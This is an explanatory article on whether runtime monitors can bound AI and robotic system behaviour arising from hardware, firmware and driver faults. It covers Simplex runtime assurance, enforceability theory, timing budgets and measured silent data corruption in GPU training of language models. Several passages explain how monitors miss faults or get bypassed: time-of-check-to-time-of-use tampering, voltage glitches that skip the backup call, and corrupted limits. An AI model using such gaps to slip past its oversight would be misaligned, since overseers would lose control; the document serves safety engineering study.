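# Can runtime monitors bound AI system behaviour that originates in hardware, firmware or drivers?

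## What is a runtime monitor, and what lies beneath it?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it runs and checks whether a stated property still holds, such as that a robot arm stays below a certain speed or that a chatbot's reply contains no private data. Engineers use monitors when they cannot prove in advance that a system will behave correctly, as is usually the case with neural networks. But the monitor is normally a program too, and it depends on the same kinds of components as the program it watches, any of which can go wrong: chips, their firmware, and the drivers and libraries between them and the program.

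Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm, and a monitor passes commands to the elbow motor only if they are below 5 amperes. The network outputs a command of 2 amperes, which the monitor passes. The program then copies the number into a packet for the motor controller, and one bit flips while the packet is in memory. Computers commonly store such a number as a power of two multiplied by a second number. The flipped bit is part of the exponent, so 1 × 2¹ becomes 1 × 2³. The motor receives 8 amperes and the arm jumps, even though the network and the monitor both worked correctly.

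*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar failure in laboratory tests of RAVEN II, a research robot for surgery that a human steers from a console, with no neural network involved. Its control software checks for motor commands above a safe current. To imitate a communication fault, the researchers altered the current values in the packets that the software sends to the motor controllers, presumably after that check. Nothing happened while the robot was initialising, but once it was following movement commands, its arms jumped abruptly and cables broke. The software raised an emergency stop too late to save the cables, each of which took almost an hour to repair. The researchers concluded that the robot had no hardware to detect unsafe motor commands and no mechanism to monitor the USB boards that carried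 them.

### The Simplex pattern

Observation alone would not have helped the robot arm, so designers connect monitors to an action. The NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) uses "runtime monitoring" for the observation alone and "runtime assurance" for a monitor together with what it triggers, such as an alarm, a shutdown or a switch to another controller.

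The basic arrangement is called Simplex. A complex function, here the neural network, generates a command. The monitor examines the command and the sensor readings. A switch then connects the motors either to the complex function or to a backup function, a simpler controller whose behaviour the designers have verified. Brat and Pai accept reduced service from the backup function because its purpose is safety.

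Deciding when to switch is difficult because machines have momentum. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that currently break no rule from the smaller set from which the backup function can keep the system within the rules indefinitely. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, so the car is in the smaller set only while *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

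At every step, the monitor uses a model of the machine to compute the state the proposed command would lead to. If that state lies in the smaller set, the command goes through. If not, the backup function acts instead, and by design this also keeps the machine inside the set. By induction, the machine never leaves the set, whatever the complex function proposes. This is proved only for the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real machine departs too far from it. The guarantee also depends on the motors carrying out the command the switch selects, which the elbow motor did not do.

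The complex function can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

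A backup function usually moves the system toward a safe state, a condition in which the system cannot cause the harm in question. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot and may circle in clear air instead. A language model in a data centre may only need to withhold its answer. Whether a state is safe depends on which harm is being considered. RAVEN II's emergency stop engages the brakes and halts the motor controllers, which keeps the arms from lunging, but Alemzadeh and colleagues also list an unresponsive robot as a hazard. They cite a 2012 report on the commercial da Vinci surgical robot, in which repeated system errors left the surgeon unable to control the arms about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas, and the team had to convert to open surgery.

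A monitor's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) places two parts of the original Simplex design in the trusted base, the backup controller and the module that monitors and switches. The scheme is attractive because the complex function stays outside, so nobody has to verify the neural network. But the monitor also needs a processor to make its comparisons, memory to hold its limits and sensors to locate the machine. Strictly speaking, these belong to the trusted base too, though the usual block diagram omits them. The designers of the F-16 system added hardware and software tests of the equipment it relies on, because if the aircraft's inertial navigation failed, the rescue manoeuvre might roll the aircraft upside down and pull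 it into the ground.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor can react only to the signals it receives. Brat and Pai mention monitoring the complex function's inputs, outputs and intermediate computation, as well as interactions at the boundary of the whole system. For the robot arm, these would be the camera image, the proposed current, the values inside the network and the arm's measured movement. Only the measured movement would have revealed the altered command, and by then the arm would have started to move.

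Monitors of AI models in data centres read other signals. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found monitors that read prompts and replies, statistics of the input data, logs of an agent's steps, and machine measurements such as delay, load and errors. They divide a system into five layers. The layer that gets the least attention is the serving infrastructure, which includes the computers, networks, storage and platform services that host the model. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Monitors that do cover the infrastructure track its availability, response time and load. A chip that returned wrong numbers at its normal speed could leave all of these measurements unchanged.

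### The layers underneath

The review treats a stack of many layers as a single layer. A fault in this stack can reach the outside world as a wrong value, a late value, a missing value, or an action that nobody requested.

The top layer is the application, in this case the robot's own program, which fetches camera images, calls the neural network and sends out commands. It may get stuck in an endless loop and send nothing. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which a default command takes over. A controller for surgical instruments in *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) uses a similar time limit. To keep an output switched on, software must renew its command every 100 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the command lapses after 500 milliseconds, and a later renewal cannot restore it.

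The model framework, such as PyTorch, turns the description of a network into a sequence of operations on arrays of numbers and allocates memory for the results. It reuses memory to save space. If a bug makes it assign a block of memory to a new operation before an earlier one has finished reading it, the earlier operation computes with the wrong numbers.

Frameworks rely for arithmetic on numerical libraries, which are collections of fast routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices, and on a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Either may reorder a sum to compute it faster. The order can change the result because a processor rounds after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, worked from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The discrepancies in a real network are mostly far smaller, but a library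 update can still change a close decision when the network and the image stay the same.

A driver is the software a computer uses to operate a particular device, such as a camera or a graphics processor. A faulty camera driver might deliver the previous image a second time. The image looks normal but is out of date, so a robot using it would steer by where objects were earlier.

Errors at the boundary with a device can spread to other parts of the system. In one experiment on the RAVEN II robot, Alemzadeh and colleagues falsified the status that the control software reads from the robot's separate safety processor, so that it showed the hardware in emergency stop. The software then entered emergency stop itself and stopped sending its regular sign of life. The safety processor contains a watchdog, a timer that halts the robot when this signal fails to arrive, so the robot stopped even though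 nobody had pressed the emergency stop button.

The operating system divides processor time and memory among programs. If it runs the control program too late, a correct value may be useless. RAVEN II has one millisecond per cycle for its calculations and for communication with the USB boards. The researchers ran into this limit when one of their tools briefly paused the program each time it inserted a fault. These delays made the calculations fail, and the instruments vibrated and moved when they should not have.

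In data centres and some vehicles, a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and lets several operating systems share one machine. It can briefly suspend one of them, for example to move it to another computer. This freezes every program running on that operating system at once, so a monitor among them cannot raise an alarm about the pause until it ends.

Firmware is software stored in a device. It starts the device and controls things such as voltages and memory timing or, in a motor controller, the current to the motor. Firmware can cause an action without a command from higher-level software. For example, if a motor controller restarts mid-movement, its firmware can set the output to a default value.

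The next layer is the chip, which executes the instructions. A defective circuit may multiply certain pairs of numbers incorrectly without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *MAVFI* (2021), which presents a tool for studying such errors in the software of small drones, they can make a drone take a detour or crash.

Everything above depends on power and on the clock, the regular pulse that triggers circuits to store their results. If the voltage sags or a pulse comes early, a circuit may not finish its work in time, and the chip stores whatever value is there. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), a study of faults that an attacker induces in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, lists flipped bits, skipped instructions and altered memory among the possible consequences. Such a fault could skip the instruction that calls the backup function.

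### Where the misbehaviour comes from

The bit in the elbow motor's packet could have flipped for different reasons, and the defences worth building depend on the cause.

It may have been a random fault, caused by radiation, ageing or a flaw in one particular chip. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur, but nobody can predict when one will happen. A second computer running the same program will probably not have the same fault at the same instant, so comparing the two has a good chance of exposing it.

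A design error is a mistake that the makers built into the circuit, firmware, driver or library, so every copy contains it. Two identical computers may well agree on the same wrong answer, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error. Failure rates are also of little help, because the error can have no effect for years and then appear every time a particular input triggers it.

Deliberate tampering differs from both because a person chooses where and when it happens. Security researchers call the interval in the opening example "time of check to time of use". *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) applies the term to the period between the safety check on a robot's command and the command's execution, and describes attacks that exploit this period to alter commands. An attacker can aim for that interval and try again after a miss, whereas radiation would hit it only by chance.

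Symptoms do not always reveal the origin of a fault. A chip may skip the same instruction whether its supply voltage dips because of a failing component, an inadequately designed power supply, or someone using a wire to tamper with the circuit board.

Anyone relying on a monitor therefore needs to know whether it can detect the effect and whether it will keep working correctly itself. A monitor that reads only what the network proposes will miss 8 amperes at the motor, but one that reads the motor's actual current might catch it if it is fast enough. The monitor can also be corrupted, because its limit of 5 amperes is a number in memory too. The same flip in the exponent would turn that 5 into 20, and the monitor would keep running with no sign of trouble and approve almost anything.

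## What can a monitor guarantee about layers it cannot see?

Whether a monitor could have saved the elbow motor depends on what it can observe and which events it can prevent. Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce given both. Much of this theory comes from computer security, where the monitor guards against an untrusted program, but the theory also applies to faulty hardware.

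### Enforcing a rule by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that follows a program step by step and can stop it just before a forbidden step. The monitor's decisions can depend only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where each violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The current never exceeds 5 amperes" is a safety property. So is "the program never sends a message after reading a file", even when breaking that rule would harm nobody.

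The proof follows from the monitor's ignorance. It sees a single run of the program, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. It can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a later step will repair it, because the program might end before that step. It must also object after a finite number of steps, or it would never intervene. Write P(σ) if the run σ obeys the rule, σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ, and ρ for any continuation. Then for every run σ:

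¬P(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that, for every ρ, ¬P(σ[..i]ρ)

In words, every run that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation can put right.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer might still come no matter how long a user has waited. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation. "The output reveals nothing about the secret" is not a safety property either, because checking it requires comparing runs with different secrets, and the monitor observes only one run. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor then also stops harmless runs.

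Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the rule is that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent one by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. If the limit were set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before it exceeded the limit.

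### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a component failure. Apart from two technical requirements, a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if every violation becomes irreparable at an event the monitor could have prevented.

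One of their examples is the rule that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the login, even though it can't prevent the failure. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. A monitor can't enforce that rule, because the violation occurs when the time runs out, and a monitor can't stop time from passing.

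Recovery procedures have the same problem. Basin and colleagues consider a system that, after a failure, must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before doing anything else. A monitor that can observe failures but not prevent them cannot enforce this, because a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

Control theorists had already drawn this distinction for factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give machine breakdowns and lost packets as examples of uncontrollable events, and Lima (2002), in *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems Supervisory Control*, lists faults and hardware limitations. Let L be the set of all event sequences that the machine can physically produce, K the set that the designers want to allow, K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A monitor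 can confine the machine to K only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The expression K̄Σᵤ stands for a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. So if the machine has behaved acceptably so far and an event occurs that nobody can prevent, the condition requires the result to still be acceptable.

When K fails this test, the designers can use a smaller set that passes it. Ramadge and Wonham prove that there is always a largest such set, although it may be empty. They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the controller can lock every door except one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. As soon as either animal leaves its starting room, the controller locks the other in. It acts long before the animals are close, just as a car's monitor has to brake long before the wall.

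For the elbow motor, the uncontrollable event is a bit that flips after the monitor has checked the command. To satisfy the condition, the monitor would have to refuse every command that a single flip could raise above 5 amperes. That rules out 2 amperes, and also 1, which becomes infinity in the common 32-bit floating-point format if the highest exponent bit flips. The only commands left are zero and numbers too small to move the arm, so the monitor can enforce the rule only by keeping the arm from moving.

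A better solution is to change what the machine can do. A current limiter on the motor's supply removes "8 amperes reach the motor" from L, so the flip no longer matters. Alternatively, the designers can put the check at the motor, after the packet has arrived, which applies the end-to-end argument from network engineering.

Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor observes every event, but a bit in a packet can flip without producing an event for the monitor to observe. Error-correcting memory can report some flips, which makes them observable events like the failure in the login example. For other flips, the monitor can observe only the effects.

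A monitor can still bound the effects of layers it cannot see if four conditions hold. The effect must cross an interface that the monitor reads. The monitor must be able to prevent a step between that interface and the harm. It must have enough time to do so. Finally, the monitor, its sensors and its path to the actuator must be intact.

### Why the monitor need not know the cause

If these conditions hold, the monitor doesn't have to identify what went wrong. A check at the motor blocks a command of 8 amperes whether the neural network produced it, a defective chip miscalculated it or a bit flipped on the way. This is the best argument for using monitors against faulty hardware, because nobody can list all the ways a chip, its firmware and its drivers might fail.

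Hobbs and colleagues describe a safety mechanism that works the same way whatever the internal structure of the controller. Verifying the mechanism gets no harder as the controller grows, and engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the controller. The proof by induction for the Simplex pattern holds for any proposed command. A neural network running on a defective chip is, mathematically, just a different controller, so the proof covers its commands too.

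In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues checked a proof of this kind with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. Their example is a vehicle that must stop at a given distance from a wall. They treat the complex function as a black box and assume only that it never accelerates the vehicle harder than the brakes can slow it down. A vehicle that starts from rest and accelerates at that limit must start braking by the halfway point, because it needs as much distance to stop as it took to gain speed.

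The monitor, however, checks the vehicle only at intervals. The vehicle may be just short of the halfway point at one check and well past it at the next, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes earlier. Slagel and colleagues report that working on the proof was crucial to discovering how long the interval can be.

The black box therefore still has one known property, its maximum acceleration, which depends on the engine and its electronics. If a fault in the motor controller's firmware made the engine pull harder than the designers thought possible, the proof would no longer apply to the vehicle. The monitor can work without information about how a command was produced, but its designers need to know what the machine can do between two checks.

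### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose first that the effect never crosses an interface the monitor reads, as with the altered packet in the robot arm. Moving the monitor or adding a sensor would help, but designers cannot always do either. Goodloe (2016), in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, reports from work at NASA that closed hardware and trade secrets can prevent a monitor from observing the data a rule refers to. Engineers may then need extra sensors, or have to rewrite the rule to use only data they can get.

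A monitor can miss a fault even at an interface it reads. Copilot, the NASA tool that Goodloe describes, generates monitors that read a program's variables at intervals, to disturb the program as little as possible. If such a monitor read the motor current every ten milliseconds, it could miss a surge that lasted one millisecond. Limiting the current also doesn't ensure that the movement is correct. If a fault changes a command from 2 amperes to 4 and the limit is 5, the monitor allows the command and the arm moves too hard.

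An obvious response is to put monitors at several interfaces. This works well if each monitor can only stop the program. Schneider shows that the program then obeys all their rules. Monitors that trigger manoeuvres are harder to combine. Goodloe warns that several may react to the same fault at once and that their manoeuvres may interfere with each other.

The monitor may also see the effect too late to prevent it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) distinguishes four kinds of event: those a monitor can both block and add, only block, only add, or only watch. For example, a monitor can block an email but not add one, and it can't take the email back once it has gone out, even if the message turns out to be wrong. It also can't take back a chatbot's reply if the user sees each word as soon as the model produces it. A monitor can still intervene if it holds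 back the whole reply until it has finished checking.

A monitor often has to send a command, such as one to brake, to make a moving machine safe, and a faulty lower layer can block that command. Designers can avoid this problem by using a brake that a spring closes and an electric current holds open. The monitor then applies the brake by cutting the current, and a power failure also applies it. This works for a robot on the floor, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent mechanism.

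Apart from time, the remaining condition is that the monitor and its connections are intact. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for a reference monitor, the part of a computer system that decides which program may use which data. It must always be invoked, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify. Anderson was concerned with hostile users, but hardware faults can also make a monitor fail any of these requirements.

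A fault can keep the monitor from being called, as in memory protection. Checking every memory access in software would be very slow, so the processor consults a table and calls the monitor only when an access looks suspicious. Schneider notes that a program can get past the monitor by corrupting this filter. A fault can corrupt it too. If a flipped bit in the table marks a forbidden area as permitted, the processor doesn't call the monitor when a program accesses that area.

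To make the monitor tamper-proof, designers prevent the monitored program from writing to the monitor's memory. This does not protect against a flipped bit, which changes the memory without a write from any program. The monitor's code may be short enough to verify, but the rest of its trusted base, such as the processor and the operating system, is far larger. If a fault crashes the monitor, the monitor must restart early enough to be useful.

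A monitor that works correctly can still miss a hazard if its sensor data is wrong. If a faulty driver keeps delivering an old distance reading of 3 metres, the monitor will let the robot drive on until it hits something. Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems Under Attacks*, study a deliberate version of this problem, in which an adversary corrupts what the controller observes. If a fault can make a dangerous situation look exactly like a harmless one, the monitor must intervene in both or risk missing the dangerous one. Stopping the robot at every reading of 3 metres would be safe, but it would cause so many unnecessary stops that most people would switch the monitor off.

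### How much time the monitor needs

For a moving machine, the need for time translates into a distance. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed *v*. The monitor checks its position every τ seconds, and after a check has revealed the danger, another δ seconds pass before the brakes take hold. In the worst case the robot crosses the monitor's limit immediately after a check. It then travels *v*(τ + δ) at full speed and needs another *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *a* is the deceleration. The limit must therefore be at least this far from the obstacle:

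*d* = *v*(τ + δ) + *v*²/2*a*

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a combined delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 0.5 metres while braking, for a total of 0.7 metres.

Suppose a driver delays the brake command by another 0.5 seconds. The robot covers an extra metre in that time, so it would need 1.7 metres to stop. With a limit of 0.7 metres, it reaches the obstacle after 0.35 seconds, a quarter of a second before the brakes take hold, and hits it at full speed, even though the monitor detected the danger on time and sent the right command. Doubling the limit to 1.4 metres would not prevent the collision, because the robot would brake only over the last 0.2 metres and still be moving at about 1.5 metres per second on impact.

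The formula also assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but a fault in the complex function might make it accelerate. If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared during the normal delay of 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.22 metres and reaches 2.4 metres per second. Stopping then takes another 0.72 metres, so the limit has to be 0.94 metres even if the driver works perfectly.

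The monitor can detect that the brakes closed late, but it can't make the driver meet the deadline. This is another form of the delivery rule of Basin and colleagues, with the brake command as the request and the closing of the brakes as the delivery. The value of δ is therefore an assumption about the driver, the operating system and the firmware. Engineers have to justify it by measurement or by design, and a delay that never occurred during testing may still occur later.

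One helpful design is a brake that closes unless the monitor keeps renewing the robot's permission to move. The surgical controller's outputs lapse in a similar way after 500 milliseconds without renewal. With the same lapse time, the robot could travel up to a metre further, but it would stop even if the driver delivered no more messages, provided the timer works. A driver that delivered old renewals late could still keep the robot moving for longer, unless each renewal carried the time the monitor issued it.

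### Physical limits compared with text and code

All these calculations rely on a boundary that engineers can write down. For the robot, the boundary is a distance that depends on speed. In Goodloe's example, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. Colleagues at NASA had found formulas that use the aircraft's relative position and velocity to determine whether a planned manoeuvre keeps them separated, and had proved the formulas' properties with a theorem prover. Goodloe's group turned these formulas into a monitor.

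Some requirements for a machine are hard to express as a formula. Goodloe mentions "do not behave erratically", which an adult understands. A rule that a car must keep five metres from any object in its path is more precise, but may not be what the expert meant.

This difficulty is normal with text and code. Suppose a language model's medical advice must be correct. A monitor can withhold each answer and usually has enough time to check it, but it lacks a way to determine whether the answer is correct. The theory of Schneider and of Basin and colleagues assumes that a computer can decide whether the events so far obey the rule. No known formula separates correct medical answers from incorrect ones in the way that a distance separates safe positions from unsafe ones.

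So the argument that the cause doesn't matter gives less protection here. If a defective chip changed a recommended dose from 5 milligrams to 50, the sentence would still be ordinary English. A monitor with a table of maximum doses could catch this error, but not a wrong diagnosis. A second neural network could judge the answers more broadly. But it also makes mistakes, so its designers can estimate how often it is right but can't offer a proof.

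No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will, for example, ever delete a certain file, even though code has an exact meaning. A monitor can reject every program that it fails to prove harmless, but it will also reject many harmless ones.

It is often easier to let the code run and restrict what it does. The ban on sending messages after reading a file needs a monitor with only two states, one for before the program has read a file and one for after. The monitor can enforce the ban without analysing the code or identifying whether a language model, a person or a hardware fault is responsible for an instruction. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. A monitor that checks only the operating system's usual function for sending will not detect a faulty driver that copies the file straight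 to the network card.

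## How do faults in the lower layers change what an AI model computes?

A sensor at the motor could have measured the result when a flipped bit turned 2 amperes into 8. A large neural network performs billions of multiplications and additions for a single answer, and a wrong number along the way has no physical effect that a sensor could measure. Many such errors disappear in later steps. Others change the answer or, during training, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

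### How a chip gets a sum wrong

A slow transistor, a sagging voltage or an early clock pulse can make a chip store a value before the circuit has finished computing it. If the transistor is only slightly slow, the correct value usually arrives in time, but it may not on a hot day or at a low voltage. Engineers call such a circuit marginal. Nothing in the chip compares the stored value with the correct one, so the chip doesn't report the error.

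*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting defects to faults that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. A defect can hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, which engineers call a stuck-at fault. The result is then wrong only if the calculation needed the other value. A radiation particle, by contrast, flips a bit once and usually leaves the circuit undamaged.

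In data centres, lasting defects seem to matter more than radiation. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption while ByteDance trained language models on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred. One GPU passed all its tests after a restart, but the fault returned a month later.

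Some of these defects appear only after a chip has been in use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had exposed only a quarter of the faults, and 40% emerged after about a year of service. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy computing gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

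A damaged GPU can compute correctly most of the time. When Zheng and colleagues reran the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs made an error every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. One of the GPUs gave wrong products only when the inputs lay in certain ranges. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run differed from the others.

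### Why error-correcting memory does not help

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few check bits with each piece of data. The most common scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that three or more flips can get past it, and that it does not cover errors on unprotected connections or during computation.

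Error-correcting code (ECC) memory checks whether data has changed since it was written, so it can't detect an arithmetic error made before then. Suppose a faulty circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and produces 14. The memory receives the 14 and calculates check bits for it. When the program reads the number back, the check bits match because the 14 has not changed.

The defective GPUs at ByteDance fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the GPUs' ECC error counts and their wrong results, and the clock speeds and temperatures looked normal. They conclude that memory did not cause the corruption in their cases. Lei and colleagues found one exception, in which a single bit of a number flipped while the number was stored in a GPU's memory. ECC should have corrected the flip but did not react, and they suspect the ECC mechanism itself had failed.

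### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much damage a flip does depends on which bit it hits. A 16-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the number *e* and the fraction bits spell *f*, the size of the stored value is, apart from special cases such as zero,

(1 + *f*/1024) × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵

For a weight of 0.01, *e* is 8 and *f* is 287, which gives about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. The exponent 8 is 01000 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2⁹, about 655. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead turns 287 into 286, which changes the weight by less than one part in a thousand.

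*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits, numbered from the right starting at 0. Flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, provided the result is still an ordinary number. The top exponent bit in the example is bit 4, so the factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in any value smaller than 2. Most numbers in a neural network are small, so flipping it usually makes them much larger.

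Many developers train language models in bfloat16, a different 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers a far wider range of numbers but stores each one less precisely, so the same two flips have larger effects. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.6%.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested which of these flips a model can tolerate during training. They trained a small language model of 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and, in one step out of ten, flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some of its matrix multiplications. Flips in the fraction bits or the sign bit made no noticeable difference. Flips in the upper exponent bits made the model worse or produced "not a number" (NaN), the result a computer returns for undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity.

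### What a defective GPU gets wrong

Many earlier experiments assumed that a fault flips one random bit in one number, but real defects may behave differently. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues instead simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, which took more than three million hours of simulator time.

The simulated GPU had only two of a real GPU's many processor blocks, to keep the work manageable. Each run fixed one wire at 0 or 1 and executed one of 63 short programs for addition, multiplication or matrix multiplication. The memory was then compared with that of a fault-free run. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hung program. In the remaining runs, the fault made no difference.

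The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values, and half of them were zeros. The researchers attribute this mostly to faults in the control logic, which schedules the work. If such a fault cancels an operation, the memory keeps the zeros it held at the start. Only 1% were infinities or NaN, and the other 48% were ordinary numbers.

Among these ordinary numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in only one bit. Tung and colleagues contrast this with the 72 to 98% that Alibaba reported in 2023 for conventional processors. The low fraction bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often.

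The wrong values also formed patterns in memory, often appearing at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position. A GPU performs the same operation on many numbers at once, so one defective circuit affects every number that passes through it. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of a processor block's output.

Lei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a real GPU. In a table of 768 by 2,048 results, the errors appeared at regular intervals, mostly in runs of four. The researchers traced them to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit. Other circuits in the same unit produced correct results from the same inputs.

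An experiment that flips one random bit can therefore exaggerate the error in a single number, because it hits the exponent too often. It also leaves out the thousands of other numbers that the same defect corrupts, and those it will corrupt later.

The simulation covered stuck-at faults but not slow circuits, which Tung and colleagues expect to produce similar patterns because the errors travel along the same paths. Because they chose where to put the faults, their results cannot show how often GPUs fail in service.

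### How often it happens

Companies with large fleets of processors can estimate how often silent data corruption occurs. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an early case in which a defective processor caused rows to go missing from a database. In its first *Gemini* report (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded six interruptions from this cause, about 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions. These figures all date from before 2025.

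Meta (2025) later put silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for the kind of bit flips radiation causes. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report counts training steps instead. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps.

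*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines, sometimes after days of investigation. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The 5.5% figure does not prove that silent corruption has become worse since Llama 3, because it also includes other numerical errors and depends on how often everything else fails.

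Lei and colleagues published the newest rate in July 2026. They reported 18 incidents, involving 13 faulty GPUs, over 35 million GPU-hours. At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to what Google expected in 2023.

Only three of the 18 incidents led to a visible training failure, so counts of interruptions, such as those for Llama 3, probably miss many cases. Eighteen is also a minimum, because the system checked only a sample of some calculations to save time, and other tests found one more faulty GPU. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, which the researchers attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. The rate therefore depends on how well a company maintains its machines as well as on the chips.

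The problem affects chips from more than one manufacturer. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed, and Meta engineers write in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) that silent corruption was one of the new kinds of failure they had to resolve when they began training on AMD's GPUs.

### How much harm it does

Researchers can measure how much worse a fault makes a model, rather than only count incidents, by training the same model with and without the fault. This is too expensive for the largest models, but Tyagi and colleagues did it with two small versions of GPT-2, which have 124 million and 355 million weights.

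They first simulated faults in NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded the errors that got past its built-in checks. Then they trained the models 7,664 times on 16 real H100s while software reproduced these errors on one of them. They judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Since fault-free runs differed from one another by up to 1%, they counted only larger changes. The results for the smaller model depended strongly on the number format (FP16 is the 16-bit format from the example above, and FP8 uses only eight bits):

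| Number format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

With FP8, a fault either did no measurable harm or ended the run. FP16 runs crashed less often but produced damaged models more often. Which format is preferable depends on the developer's priorities, because a crash wastes time but the developer knows it happened.

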